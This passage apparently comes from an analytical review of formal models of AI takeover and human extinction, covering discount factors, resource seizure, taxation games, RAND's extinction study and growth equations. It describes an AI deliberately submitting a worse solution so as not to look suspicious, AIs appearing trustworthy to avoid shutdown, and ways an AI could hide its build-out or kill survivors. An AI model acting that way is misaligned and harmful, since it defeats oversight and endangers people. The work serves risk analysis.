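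The evidence for a stable, long-range goal is weaker. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values a high score for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, for example to avoid modification or gain influence later, but their method can't tell the two apart. The difference is crucial in Saklakov's model. A system that cares only about its score on the current task has a discount factor near zero for everything afterwards, so it would gain nothing from a long future without human control. A system that behaves well now to protect a distant aim is the patient agent his model describes. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation, since a model might reason about graders when writing code but not in ordinary conversation.

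Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goal. Gallow found a bias towards doing so, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. A model can include goal drift. If the AI expects a 1% chance per step of losing its present goal, whether it cooperates or takes over, its effective *γ* falls from 0.99 to about 0.98. With a 1% shutdown risk, the chance of success it needs to prefer takeover then rises from 51% to 68%. If human retraining is the main cause of drift, however, taking over would protect the goal, so the AI would have a stronger motive to do it.

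A fixed shutdown risk is the least realistic of the three premises. People decide whether to keep a system running partly by how it behaves in tests, so an AI can lower that risk, *p*, by doing well in them. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which the model obtained the correct answers without authorisation and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also found models that recognised a test for reward-seeking and chose the user's preference because they thought graders would reward that. An AI can therefore try to appear trustworthy instead of cooperating honestly or attempting takeover. In Saklakov's equations, a lower *p* makes takeover less attractive for now, but the measured value of *p* then depends on tests that the AI may have learned to pass.

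## What would happen to humans afterwards: models of trade, theft and indifference

Saklakov's model leaves out what happens to people after a takeover. An AI that has the goal of staying on must make people unable to switch it off. Killing them would achieve that, but so might guarding its own power supply, so a motive to take over isn't necessarily a motive to kill. How the AI then treats people depends on what it gains or loses by leaving them alive. Most models of that choice assume the AI gives human welfare no weight, and they differ mainly over whether living people reduce the AI's resources or add to them.

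### An AI with no interest in the place where people live

The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model in which this doesn't follow. They divide the universe into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and an action can use up resources, produce new ones or change the region's state. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. It is indifferent to a region if it values every possible state of that region equally.

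Suppose people live in a region the agent is indifferent to, and the agent could build solar panels there. Making the panels takes energy, but they eventually produce more than that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for actions like these, which use resources at first but don't leave the agent with fewer in the end. If the agent adds a cheap lunch to any plan that leaves the human region alone, it loses nothing there, because it doesn't care what happens there, and it gains energy to spend elsewhere. If that energy lets it achieve more elsewhere than it ever could without it, every optimal plan includes gathering resources in the human region.

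An agent that cares a little about people may still take their resources. Suppose the agent values the best state of the human region 5 more than the worst, and can achieve a value of 100 elsewhere without the region's resources. If those resources would raise the 100 to 110, every optimal plan takes some of them. If they would raise it only to 103, the theorem no longer guarantees that.

The same paper has a toy example in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy or spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1, and it tries to maximize its score, the number of 1s in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about one region of four 0s and is indifferent to the human region, which also has four bits. If it leaves the human region alone, it can burn two of its own 0s to flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns all four human bits, it can flip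 all four of its own 0s, for a score of 4. An agent that cares about the human region also changes it, setting bits to 1 or burning them until at most one 0 is left, whatever arrangement the inhabitants preferred.

The general theorem is weaker than the toy example. It guarantees that the agent takes at least one action in the human region that brings in new resources, and buying a tonne of zinc from people would count. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the agent would trade as long as trading brought in more than taking. To derive extinction from their theorem, a modeller must also assume that taking brings in more than trading and that people can't live on what the agent leaves.

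They think the first of these is likely if the AI is much stronger than humanity. By their figures, a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds around 100 million joules in living matter. It doesn't help that there is far more energy in space, because an agent could take both. To defend Tipler's view, someone would have to show that stripping the Earth costs more than it yields. (The energy in living matter equals only about ten days of sunlight, so the lasting prize would be the land.)

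Some of the model's assumptions may make stripping the human region of resources look easier than it would be. The agent acts in all regions at once, so acting in the human region never takes its attention away from anything else. Only the final state counts, so a slow gain is as good as a fast one. The agent also always finds the best plan, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede no real system could do.

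### Goods missing from the objective

People might instead give an AI an objective that covers only part of what they care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes. People want more of each, but resources are limited. The AI's objective includes some of the attributes and omits at least one. If the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the AI could do better on its objective by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included one.

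Their illustration is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four values can't add up to more than 100. Suppose none can fall below zero and the site starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. An AI that maximises only revenue and engagement can first raise the total to as much as 20, when all four stand at 5. If it keeps optimising, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1, which leaves the designers worse off than at the start.

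The theorem's implications for human survival depend on which attribute is omitted and how low it can go. If it is the number of living people, the minimum is zero and the theorem implies extinction. If it is freedom or leisure, the minimum could leave eight billion people alive but miserable. A second theorem shows that human utility falls below any given level if two further conditions hold. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

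Both theorems also make the strong assumption that more of one attribute always leaves less room for the others. If the attribute is the number of living people, this means that each additional person, on balance, reduces how much the AI can get of what it wants. But if people mine the zinc that the AI turns into paperclips, fewer people may mean fewer paperclips, and the proof no longer works.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the bad result. The first is for the AI to hold constant every attribute that its objective omits, so that any gain on a suitably chosen objective also benefits people. The second is for people to keep revising the objective, provided the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. An AI that has taken power could refuse the revisions, so the second way works only while people are in control.

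Putting every attribute in the objective would not guarantee safety. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines when maximising a stand-in for one's real goals does harm. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, summarise his criticism of the earlier model: an objective can be faulty without leaving anything out. They then study an AI that values everything people value but weighs it differently. For any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some objective of this kind makes that state the AI's favourite, however bad it is for people.

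For example, suppose the AI has ten units of land to divide between human habitat and factories. If it values each unit of habitat at 1 and each unit of factories at 2, it builds factories on all ten, even though it places some value on habitat. But suppose each extra unit of either matters less than the one before, so that the AI maximises the square root of habitat plus twice the square root of factories. It then leaves people two units. Even if it weighs factories a hundred times as heavily as habitat, it leaves people about one ten-thousandth of the land, or some 15,000 square kilometres on Earth. A slight concern for people might therefore save some of them, depending on how quickly the value the AI places on extra factories declines.

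Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that catastrophic objectives exist, even among those that match human values very closely. To say how likely training is to produce one, they would need a probability distribution over the objectives that training can produce, which they don't have.

### People as taxpayers

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, reaches a more hopeful result by treating people as producers. He assumes that the AI cares nothing for people but wants something they have, such as zinc. People can still punish the AI in the first of his four games, but in the other three it is too strong for them to do so.

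| Game | What people can do | AI's payoffs, highest first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Punish theft | Unpunished theft *S*, trade *E*, punished theft −*P* | Trade, if punishing costs people less than the theft |
| Competing AIs | Move to a rival AI's territory | Theft *S*, skimming *T*, theft after people have left *s*, trade *E* | Skimming, if the AI is patient |
| One dominant AI | Nothing | Theft *S*, taxation *T*, theft from a ruined population *s*, trade *E* | Taxation, if the AI is patient |
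| Trade on credit | Produce only enough to live on | Theft of a surplus *S*, trade *E*, ignoring people *I*, theft from people with no surplus *s* | Payment in advance if the AI is patient; otherwise it ignores people |

In every game, people do best when the AI trades. In the sanctions game, they lose *H* if they leave a theft unpunished and *C* if they punish it, so the threat to punish is credible only when *C* is smaller than *H*. In the game with competing AIs, people who flee to a rival AI still lose something to it, but less than if they stayed with an AI that takes everything.

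The games with competing AIs and with one dominant AI lead to the same equation. The AI can take everything now, earn *S*, and then earn only *s* in each later period, because people have fled or have little reason to mine more zinc. Or it can take a smaller amount *T* in every period. With *δ* as the discount factor, which was *γ* in Saklakov's model,

value of theft = *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*)

value of taxation = *T*/(1 − *δ*).

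Taxation is at least as good as theft if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left-hand side is the discounted value of the output the AI loses by stealing, and the right-hand side is what it gains immediately. If *S* is 100, *T* is 20 and *s* is 5, the inequality holds when *δ* is at least 80/95, or about 0.84. When *δ* is 0.9, taxation is worth 200 and theft 145. When *δ* is 0.8, taxation is worth 100 and theft 120.

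Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, since people can back it up and it has no natural lifespan. But a long life doesn't make an agent care about the distant future. The test also depends on the length of a period, which here is roughly how long people take to replace what the AI took. Suppose that is a year, and the AI values each hour at 0.9999 of the one before. Over a year, this small hourly discount compounds to a *δ* of about 0.42, so the AI steals everything.

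In the credit game, the AI has only one opportunity to take from people, so it has no future tax revenue to protect. People respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay before they mine it. It pays if *β*, its discount factor over the wait for delivery, is at least *I*/*E*, the value of ignoring people divided by the value of trade. If ignoring people is worth 20 to the AI and trade is worth 40, *β* must be at least 0.5.

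This is the least convincing of the four games. It ends when people deliver the zinc, before the AI can take back what it paid. It treats humanity as a single player, although one mining company might produce a surplus even if others refused. The AI in the game also can't force anyone to work. Thompson discusses slavery separately and argues that a patient AI would give its slaves food, health care and education if that raised their output. He presents this as a limit on cruelty, but the slaves would still have lost control permanently.

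Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient.

But none of his games gives the AI the option of killing everyone. Even after a theft, the ruined population goes on producing *s* in every period. If the theft killed everyone, *s* would be zero, and the patience the AI needs to prefer taxation to theft would fall from 0.84 to 0.80. Within the model, extinction therefore leaves the AI even worse off than ruin does, but only while it has no better use for the things people need to live.

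Here, patience discourages the AI from taking everything, whereas in Saklakov's model it gave the AI a reason to take over. Some researchers propose building short-sighted AIs because these would have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since a short-sighted AI that did have power would take everything. Both arguments can be right, in which case short-sightedness makes a takeover less likely but its consequences worse. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would have no reason to seize power in Saklakov's model with a 1% shutdown risk, but it would steal everything in the example above.

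### When the land is worth more without people

After a theft, Thompson's dominant AI gets only what the ruined population still produces. The following extension, which is not in his paper, lets the AI use the land and energy itself and earn *m* per period. Theft is then worth *S* + *δm*/(1 − *δ*), and the AI prefers taxation only if

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *m*).

With *S* at 100 and *T* at 20, the patience needed rises quickly as *m* approaches *T*:

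| What the AI earns without people (*m*) | Patience needed for taxation (*δ*) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 15 | 0.94 |
| 19 | 0.99 |
| 20 or more | No discount factor below 1 is enough |

Once *m* is at least *T*, the AI does better by stealing than by trading, however patient it is, because theft gives it more now and at least as much later. Thompson's three conditions then no longer describe the worst case, since even a patient AI takes everything.

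A more patient AI can even be worse for people. Suppose *m* is 25 and the AI has to spend 200 to clear the land and build its own machinery. Theft then brings an immediate loss of 100, followed by 25 per period instead of 20. An AI with a *δ* below 0.96 would keep taxing, and one with a *δ* above 0.96 would clear the land.

Today *m* is close to zero, because AI systems depend on people to run power stations and make chips. If *m* started at 5 and grew by 10% per period while *T* stayed at 20, it would overtake *T* after 15 periods. But better technology could also raise *T* by making people more productive, so a modeller would need to forecast both numbers to predict whether people remain worth taxing.

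For everyone to die, *m* would have to exceed *T* for every group of people, not just on average, and removing even the last, most remote group would have to be worth the effort. Otherwise, the AI might clear fertile plains for solar panels but go on taxing miners in the mountains, where the land has few other uses. It might also keep the most productive 1% of people.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of staying alive

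Thompson anticipates the objection that a superintelligence could mine zinc better than people can. He replies with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an hour of the AI's processing yields either 100 kilograms of zinc or ten spacecraft designs, while an hour of human work yields one kilogram of zinc and no designs. If the AI mines 100 kilograms itself, it gives up ten designs. It is better off leaving the mining to people if it can get 100 hours of their work in exchange for something worth less than those ten designs.

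In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin connect this reasoning with a comparison between people and ants. They describe the argument that an AI might keep humans around to trade with because its own time always has other uses, and they suggest that Restrepo (2025), *We Won't be Missed*, could be read as a formal version of that argument. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, considers an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

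A shrinking share needn't mean low wages. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's conclusion that average wages would be higher than before, if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. But people also need land, food and energy, and an AI may want the same land and energy. Suppose it can reproduce a person's daily work with $2 of computing power, so the work is worth at most $2 to it. If the land and energy that keep the person alive would earn it $5 a day in another use, it loses at least $3 for every day the person lives.

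Comparative advantage still holds in this example, because the AI does better by trading with the person than by ignoring them while they are alive. But the principle assumes that both traders exist, and doesn't imply that the AI gains from the person's existence. A builder might find some use for ants and still have no reason to spare a nest where the house should go. An AI that can take land at will also doesn't need the owner's consent, as a buyer in a market would.

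Thompson suggests that if an AI needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, people could pay it to do less harm. They would have to pay with something the AI wants and can't simply take, and an AI that needs nothing from people may not want anything they could offer.

### Gans's self-regulating paperclip maximiser

The economist Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that an AI might never acquire this much power. He starts from a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one. If an AI that wants to make paperclips is stronger than everyone else and always has a use for more resources, it takes them all. But it has no power to take anything when people first switch it on, so it has to acquire that power first.

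Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI specialised in gaining power. If an AI built to make paperclips switched on such an AI, the new AI would become stronger and take everyone's resources, including those of the first AI, so no paperclips would be made. The first AI has the same difficulty controlling a power-seeking AI that people have controlling AI, so it never switches one on. It gets its resources through voluntary trade, and people are no worse off for its existence.

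The argument turns a common reason for worry into a restraint, but the restraint is fragile. Gans acknowledges that it fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals. It also fails if the AI learns to control its creations better than people can, so progress in alignment could remove it. And it doesn't apply if a person, rather than a paperclip maximiser, builds the power-seeking AI.

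### Which assumptions lead to which outcome

In the table, "subjection" means people survive under an AI's control. "Coexistence" means they keep enough control to trade with it, or it leaves them alone.

| Model | Extinction | Subjection | Coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Taking beats trading, and nobody can live on what is left | The AI wants the human region arranged its own way, with people in it | Trading beats taking, or taking costs more than it yields |
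| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | The objective omits human lives, and each person is a net cost | The objective protects lives but omits freedom | People keep revising the objective, or the AI holds omitted goods constant |
| Thompson | Not among the outcomes | Sanctions fail, and the AI skims, taxes or takes everything | Sanctions are credible, or the AI pays in advance or ignores people |
| Extension with *m* | *m* exceeds *T* for every group, by enough to repay the cost of removing it | *T* exceeds *m* for at least some people, and the AI is patient | Sanctions are credible |
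| Gans | The AI gains power without changing its goals, and uses everything people need | More power stops being worth its cost before the AI can overpower everyone | The AI can't control a stronger AI, so it never builds one |

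## From control over the world to the death of everyone

Even an AI that would gain by removing people would have to kill every one of them or make the planet uninhabitable to cause extinction. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) complains that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science of a misaligned superintelligence, then cover the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs". Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, thinks the killing is the part that most needs an argument.

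### What has to happen after a catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that extinction needs its own explanation, separate from disempowerment or irreversible collapse, because people live far apart, in very different circumstances, and some can adapt even to severe disruption. For an extinction that begins with a disaster, they set out an illustrative chain of events:

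1. AI contributes to a hazard.
2. The hazard has serious effects in the physical world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to stop them fail.
5. A catastrophe engulfs civilisation.
6. People fail to preserve what they need to survive or recover.
7. The outcome becomes permanent.

Each transition requires separate evidence, and some may happen at the same time. Blocking a transition that is essential to one route reduces the risk from that route, but other routes may remain open.

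A nuclear war could kill most people without causing extinction. Archer (2026), in *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?*, cites an estimate from *Nature Food* that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, largely through famine. As many as 3.3 billion people could still be alive. To show how a disaster leads to extinction, a modeller also needs to explain what kills the survivors.

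The chain is less helpful at its final step, because Sienicki and Sienicki let it end in either extinction or irreversible collapse. After an irreversible collapse, the survivors might live as scattered farmers for thousands of years. A model of extinction has to follow the number of people alive all the way to zero and allow for the time this takes. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who can no longer have children are not yet extinct, and even if all births stopped tomorrow, the last person might live for another century or so.

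### Who, if anyone, intends the killing

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the routes by intent. An event is unintentional if nobody intends to kill. Intentional events are divided by whether the intent lies with a state, another institution, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. A case that fits several categories goes into the first one it matches, in that order. An intent to kill only some people makes the event intentional if nearly everyone dies as a result.

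Critch and Tsimerman describe the five categories as exhaustive, which is true for events in which people are killed. They deliberately leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. If each generation were half the size of the one before, a population of 8.3 billion would shrink to about one person after 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, without anyone dying early.

The tree makes it harder to overlook a culprit, but it doesn't list physical causes. The same pathogen could appear under a state, a company or an AI, and a modeller would describe its spread with much the same equations. Intent matters more after the first wave of deaths, because an AI that wants everyone dead would keep looking for neutral islanders, while a government that wants to win a war has no reason to hunt them down.

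Critch and Tsimerman also use "omnicide" for the killing of "all or almost all humans", which is broader than extinction. Their examples for states and institutions describe disasters worse than any in history, but both leave survivors. In the example for states, automated defences escalate a border conflict into a global war that kills almost everyone. In the example for institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases pathogens, and "most humans die in the ensuing months".

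### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon made a more direct attempt in a May 2025 report for RAND, an American research organisation. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They counted only the complete loss of the species as extinction, and asked whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

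The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the exercise a set of simulations. Vermeer's account reads more like an engineering assessment, in which three researchers took known dangers, imagined an AI controlling them, and looked for the point at which people would still survive.

They examined three technologies, starting with nuclear weapons. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, and the team concluded that even launching all of them would probably leave survivors. People are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone, there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

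Engineered pandemics worried them more. They thought pathogens could probably be made lethal to nearly everyone infected, and that an AI might spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so the AI would need another way to reach them.

People could survive ordinary climate change from carbon dioxide, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But far more potent greenhouse gases exist, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to get them produced on an industrial scale while evading international monitoring.

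The team decided that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without people. An AI that lacked any one of them would fail. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but can't be ruled out, and he says somebody might create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

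That result is more cautious than the original hypothesis, and it covers only deliberate attempts using three technologies. If machines expanded over the world's farmland without any wish to harm people, the first requirement would disappear. If robots did all the work, human helpers might not be needed either. The machines would still need control over physical systems and independence from human labour, because otherwise people could stop the expansion or the machines would break down.

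### Counting the survivors

Vermeer illustrates the difficulty with a pathogen that kills 99.99% of people. Out of 8.3 billion, that leaves 830,000 survivors. The calculation for several harms in a row is

survivors = *N* × *f*₁ × *f*₂ × *f*₃ …

where *N* is the starting population and each *f* is the share who live through one harm. Two harms that each kill 99.99% seem to leave only 83 people, and a third seems to leave nobody. But this is correct only if surviving one harm makes a person no more likely to survive the next.

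Isolation breaks that assumption. A community on a remote island may avoid a pandemic, a war and a collapse in food imports for the same reason, namely that it has little contact with anywhere else and grows its own food. Suppose 100,000 people are out of reach of all three harms:

| Harms so far, each killing 99.99% of those exposed | Survivors if everyone is exposed every time | Survivors if 100,000 people are never exposed |
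|---|---|---|
| 1 | 830,000 | 930,000 |
| 2 | 83 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 100,000 |

The protected group is about one person in 83,000, few enough to leave out of a model of deaths worldwide, but a model of extinction has to include them because its result depends on whether they survive.

Dependence can also make things worse. People who live through a pandemic may have lost their doctors, fuel and food deliveries, so a harsh winter that would normally kill few of them could kill many. The modeller must therefore use the share of *remaining* people who survive the second harm, not the share who would have survived it in a healthy world. Some harms, such as a change in the whole atmosphere, reach everyone, including people on an island that keeps out infected travellers.

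How the survivors are distributed also matters. If a harm spares one person in 10,000 at random, a town of 10,000 has one survivor on average, while a city of ten million has a thousand. If it spares isolated communities instead, the survivors already have neighbours, tools and fields. The SIR model predicts how many people stay uninfected, but not whether any of them could find each other.

### How few people are enough

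Vermeer assumes that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. This is a judgement, since nobody can test it. Conservation biologists have long used a rule of thumb that a population needs about 50 breeding adults to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and about 500 to keep its genetic variety over many generations. The total population has to be larger, because children, old people and adults without children don't count towards those numbers.

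Genes are only one constraint on survival. Five hundred people in one valley might all starve after a single failed harvest. Splitting them into five groups of a hundred would make them less vulnerable to local disasters, but more vulnerable to inbreeding unless the groups met. Survivors would also need to know how to grow food where they were. A city office worker and a subsistence farmer count equally in the arithmetic above, though their chances of survival would differ a good deal.

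If humanity needs at least 3,000 people to survive, a harm would have to kill about 99.99996% of the population to cause extinction. To leave fewer than one survivor, it would have to kill about 99.99999999%. Nobody can estimate the lethality of an unprecedented event to that many decimal places. It makes more sense to ask which groups a harm would miss, how large they are, and what would happen to them next.

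### Whether people would notice

Kaveh grants that superintelligence is possible and could have the wrong goals, but he thinks the scenarios treat the physical world like a computer that a clever enough intruder can hack. Moving the material for a machine civilisation around the planet takes a long time, and he argues that the logistics would make it impossible to prepare a coordinated worldwide attack undetected. Like titotal, he rejects the comparison with chess.

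Kaveh mainly criticizes AI 2027, in which the AI kills people once they are in the way of its spreading factories and solar panels. He calls extinction within the decade, or within the foreseeable future, highly unrealistic.

A simple calculation supports him as far as secrecy is concerned. If a plan needs *n* separate sites, and people have a chance *d* of discovering each one in time, then

chance that nobody discovers any of them = (1 − *d*)^*n*.

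With a 1% chance of discovery per site, a plan with 100 sites stays secret 37% of the time. With 1,000 sites, it stays secret about once in 23,000 attempts. A larger operation is therefore much harder to hide, even when each part is well hidden.

But the formula assumes that discoveries are independent, which was also the weak point in the survivor arithmetic. If all 1,000 sites look like ordinary businesses, inspectors who misunderstand one will probably misunderstand the others. The AI may not even need to hide its factories. People build factories and power plants openly because they want what these produce, and an AI that ran them well might get permission to build more. People would then know about the machinery but not its eventual purpose.

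Archer expects people to notice an industrial build-out on that scale and fight back by cutting the power, destroying servers or wrecking the machines. He adds that an AI that killed most people too early would lose the workers who maintain its electricity grid, cooling systems and chip factories. This is a strong objection to a sudden attack by an AI that still depends on human labour. It is much weaker once robots can do the maintenance and make more robots, and by then people may have missed their best chance to resist.

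Kaveh and Archer therefore give good reasons to doubt a quick, secret extinction in the near future. The stronger claim, "probably ever", is harder to support, because slow logistics only delay an AI that can wait.

### When there is no deadline

Critics of the RAND report argued that Vermeer's team had studied three known technologies one by one, when a more capable planner might combine them or find others. They also argued that the team had used the wrong threshold. Conquerors rarely kill everyone to take control. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. Once an AI had similar control over the whole world, the critics said, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

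The Dutch case supports the claim about control better than the claim about extinction. Nearly all of the population survived the surrender, and the occupation ended five years later with outside help. If an AI controlled everything, there would be no outside help, but it would still need a reason to kill everyone rather than keep them subjugated.

RAND's team recognised that extinction would take continued action after society collapsed, so it required the AI to be able to manage without people. The team didn't examine in detail how much a machine economy could do with that ability over decades or centuries.

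A lasting hazard can cause extinction even if many people survive the initial disaster. Suppose 1,000 isolated communities survive, and each has a 5% chance per year of being destroyed, independently of the others. After a century, about six remain on average. After two centuries, the chance that even one is left is about 3%.

That result depends on every community facing the same hazard. Suppose ten of the thousand are better hidden, or live on land that nobody wants, and face a hazard of 1% a year. The average hazard at the start is still almost exactly 5%, but the chance that at least one community lasts two centuries rises from 3% to 77%. The more exposed communities disappear early, so the outcome depends on those ten. It would also depend on births if survivors could found new communities faster than the old ones disappeared.

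A model of sustained killing must therefore include the lowest hazard that any surviving group faces and a reason why that hazard would persist. The hazard might rise if an AI searched for people with improving tools, but an AI that only used up land might never reach the last few inhabited valleys.

### Losing land, food and a habitable climate

Critch and Tsimerman's example of unintentional omnicide works through the economy. AI systems first take over business correspondence, and then humanoid robots become common as assistants and friends. Some countries grant robots legal rights, and robots join the workforce as legal persons. They become the world's main producers and consumers, and outnumber people as voters. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines becomes more profitable than growing food. In some places, pollution that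 is harmless to machines also rises.

People protest, but by then they have little money or political power. Robots kill some violent protesters as pests. Most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture, though nobody in the story aims to kill humanity.

Taking most of the world's cropland would not be enough to starve everyone. The world has about 16 million square kilometres of it, so an average square kilometre supports roughly 500 people. If machines took 99.9% of it, the rest could still feed about eight million. A population of 3,000 would need only about six square kilometres at today's average yields. To starve everyone, machines would have to take, poison or shade nearly every plot, including those of farmers who eat what they grow and sell nothing.

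The timing depends on how the machines expand. If they take 10% of the *remaining* cropland each year, and the number of people it can feed falls in proportion, then

people fed after *t* years = 8.3 billion × 0.9^*t*.

If machines take 10% of the remaining cropland each year and the population shrinks in proportion, 2.9 billion people are left after ten years and 43 million after fifty, and it takes about 140 years for the population to fall to 3,000. If machines instead take 10% of the original cropland each year, none remains after ten years. The first year's loss is the same in both cases. To choose between them, a modeller has to know whether the last fields are as useful to machines as the first, and whether people can still protect any of them.

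A change in temperature would leave fewer exceptions. Critch and Tsimerman don't calculate this, but basic physics allows a rough estimate. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and if it comes from fuel or nuclear reactors, it adds to what the planet must radiate. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, measured from absolute zero. The Earth's effective radiating temperature is about 255 kelvin, so

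warming ≈ 255 × [(1 + *H*/120,000)^(1/4) − 1] °C,

where *H* is the added heat in terawatts. At today's 20 terawatts, the result is about a hundredth of a degree. At 12,000 terawatts, 600 times present use, it is about 6°C. At 120,000 terawatts, it is about 48°C, which would leave no place where people could live without artificial cooling. The formula ignores feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour, which could make the warming greater.

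The AI could cause extinction by this route without searching for anyone, but only if the economy used thousands of times as much energy as it does today and the AI had no reason to stop the growth or send the heat elsewhere. Machines work less well when they are hot, so the AI might limit the warming for its own sake. That limit would depend on what its equipment tolerated, and might be too hot for people to survive.

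Slow loss of this kind is easier to model than sudden killing. Researchers can measure farmland, crop yields, energy use and temperature, and they already know much about how these affect the number of people the planet can support. A model can use those relationships without guessing what secret plan a superintelligence would choose. It would also predict intermediate changes, such as falling food production, that people could check against events while many of them were still alive.

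Modelling a sudden attack requires estimating how effective hidden weapons would be against uncounted people in unmonitored places. Raising lethality from 99.99% to 99.99999% reduces the survivors from 830,000 to 830, and no existing data could distinguish those two cases in advance. The difficulty of modelling a sudden attack doesn't make it unlikely, and an AI that wanted people dead might prefer one because they would have little time to respond.

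A slow-loss model also has a serious weakness, because people would have years to react. They might reserve land for farming, ration energy or shut the machines down. The equations for food and heat don't cover whether people would still have the power to do these things, which depends largely on how fast the machine economy grows compared with people's ability to restrain it.

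## Equations for growth and competition over time

Whether people could stop machines from taking the last farmland depends on how quickly the machines and the AI that runs them improve. Growth models describe this improvement with equations in which a system's current state determines how fast it changes, much as the SIR model does for an epidemic.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Let *A* be the capability of the best AI systems on some numerical scale. If those systems help with the research that improves them, the rate of improvement depends on *A* itself:

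d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*φ*.

Here *k* sets the overall speed, and the exponent *φ* determines how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. When *φ* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. When *φ* is below 1, doubling *A* less than doubles the rate, perhaps because researchers have already found the easy ideas. When *φ* is above 1, it more than doubles the rate. If *A* starts at 1, then for any *φ* other than 1

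*A*(*t*) = [1 + (1 − *φ*)*kt*]^(1/(1 − *φ*)).

When *φ* is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero and *A* becomes infinite at time 1/((*φ* − 1)*k*). The table uses *k* = 0.5.

| *φ* | *A* at time 2 | *A* at time 5 | *A* at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 9.3 | 58 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 12 | 148 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 32 | Infinite |

At time 2, the highest and lowest values differ by less than a fifth, so someone who can measure capability only to within about 10% can't tell which row applies. By time 10, the rows describe very different futures. An epidemic model is less sensitive to small differences over the long run because an epidemic runs out of people to infect, while this equation has no such limit.

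### How long each round of improvement takes

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats the equation's prediction of infinite capability as a sign that the model must fail before that point, though it may fit well until then. He mainly objects that the equation lets every improvement feed back instantly. In reality, when an AI system helps to build its successor, designing, training and testing the successor takes time. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this process the generation time.

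If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by that date, however steeply the gains rise. For example, if *φ* is again 1.2 but improvements take effect once per unit of time instead of continuously, *A* is about 370 at time 10 instead of infinite.

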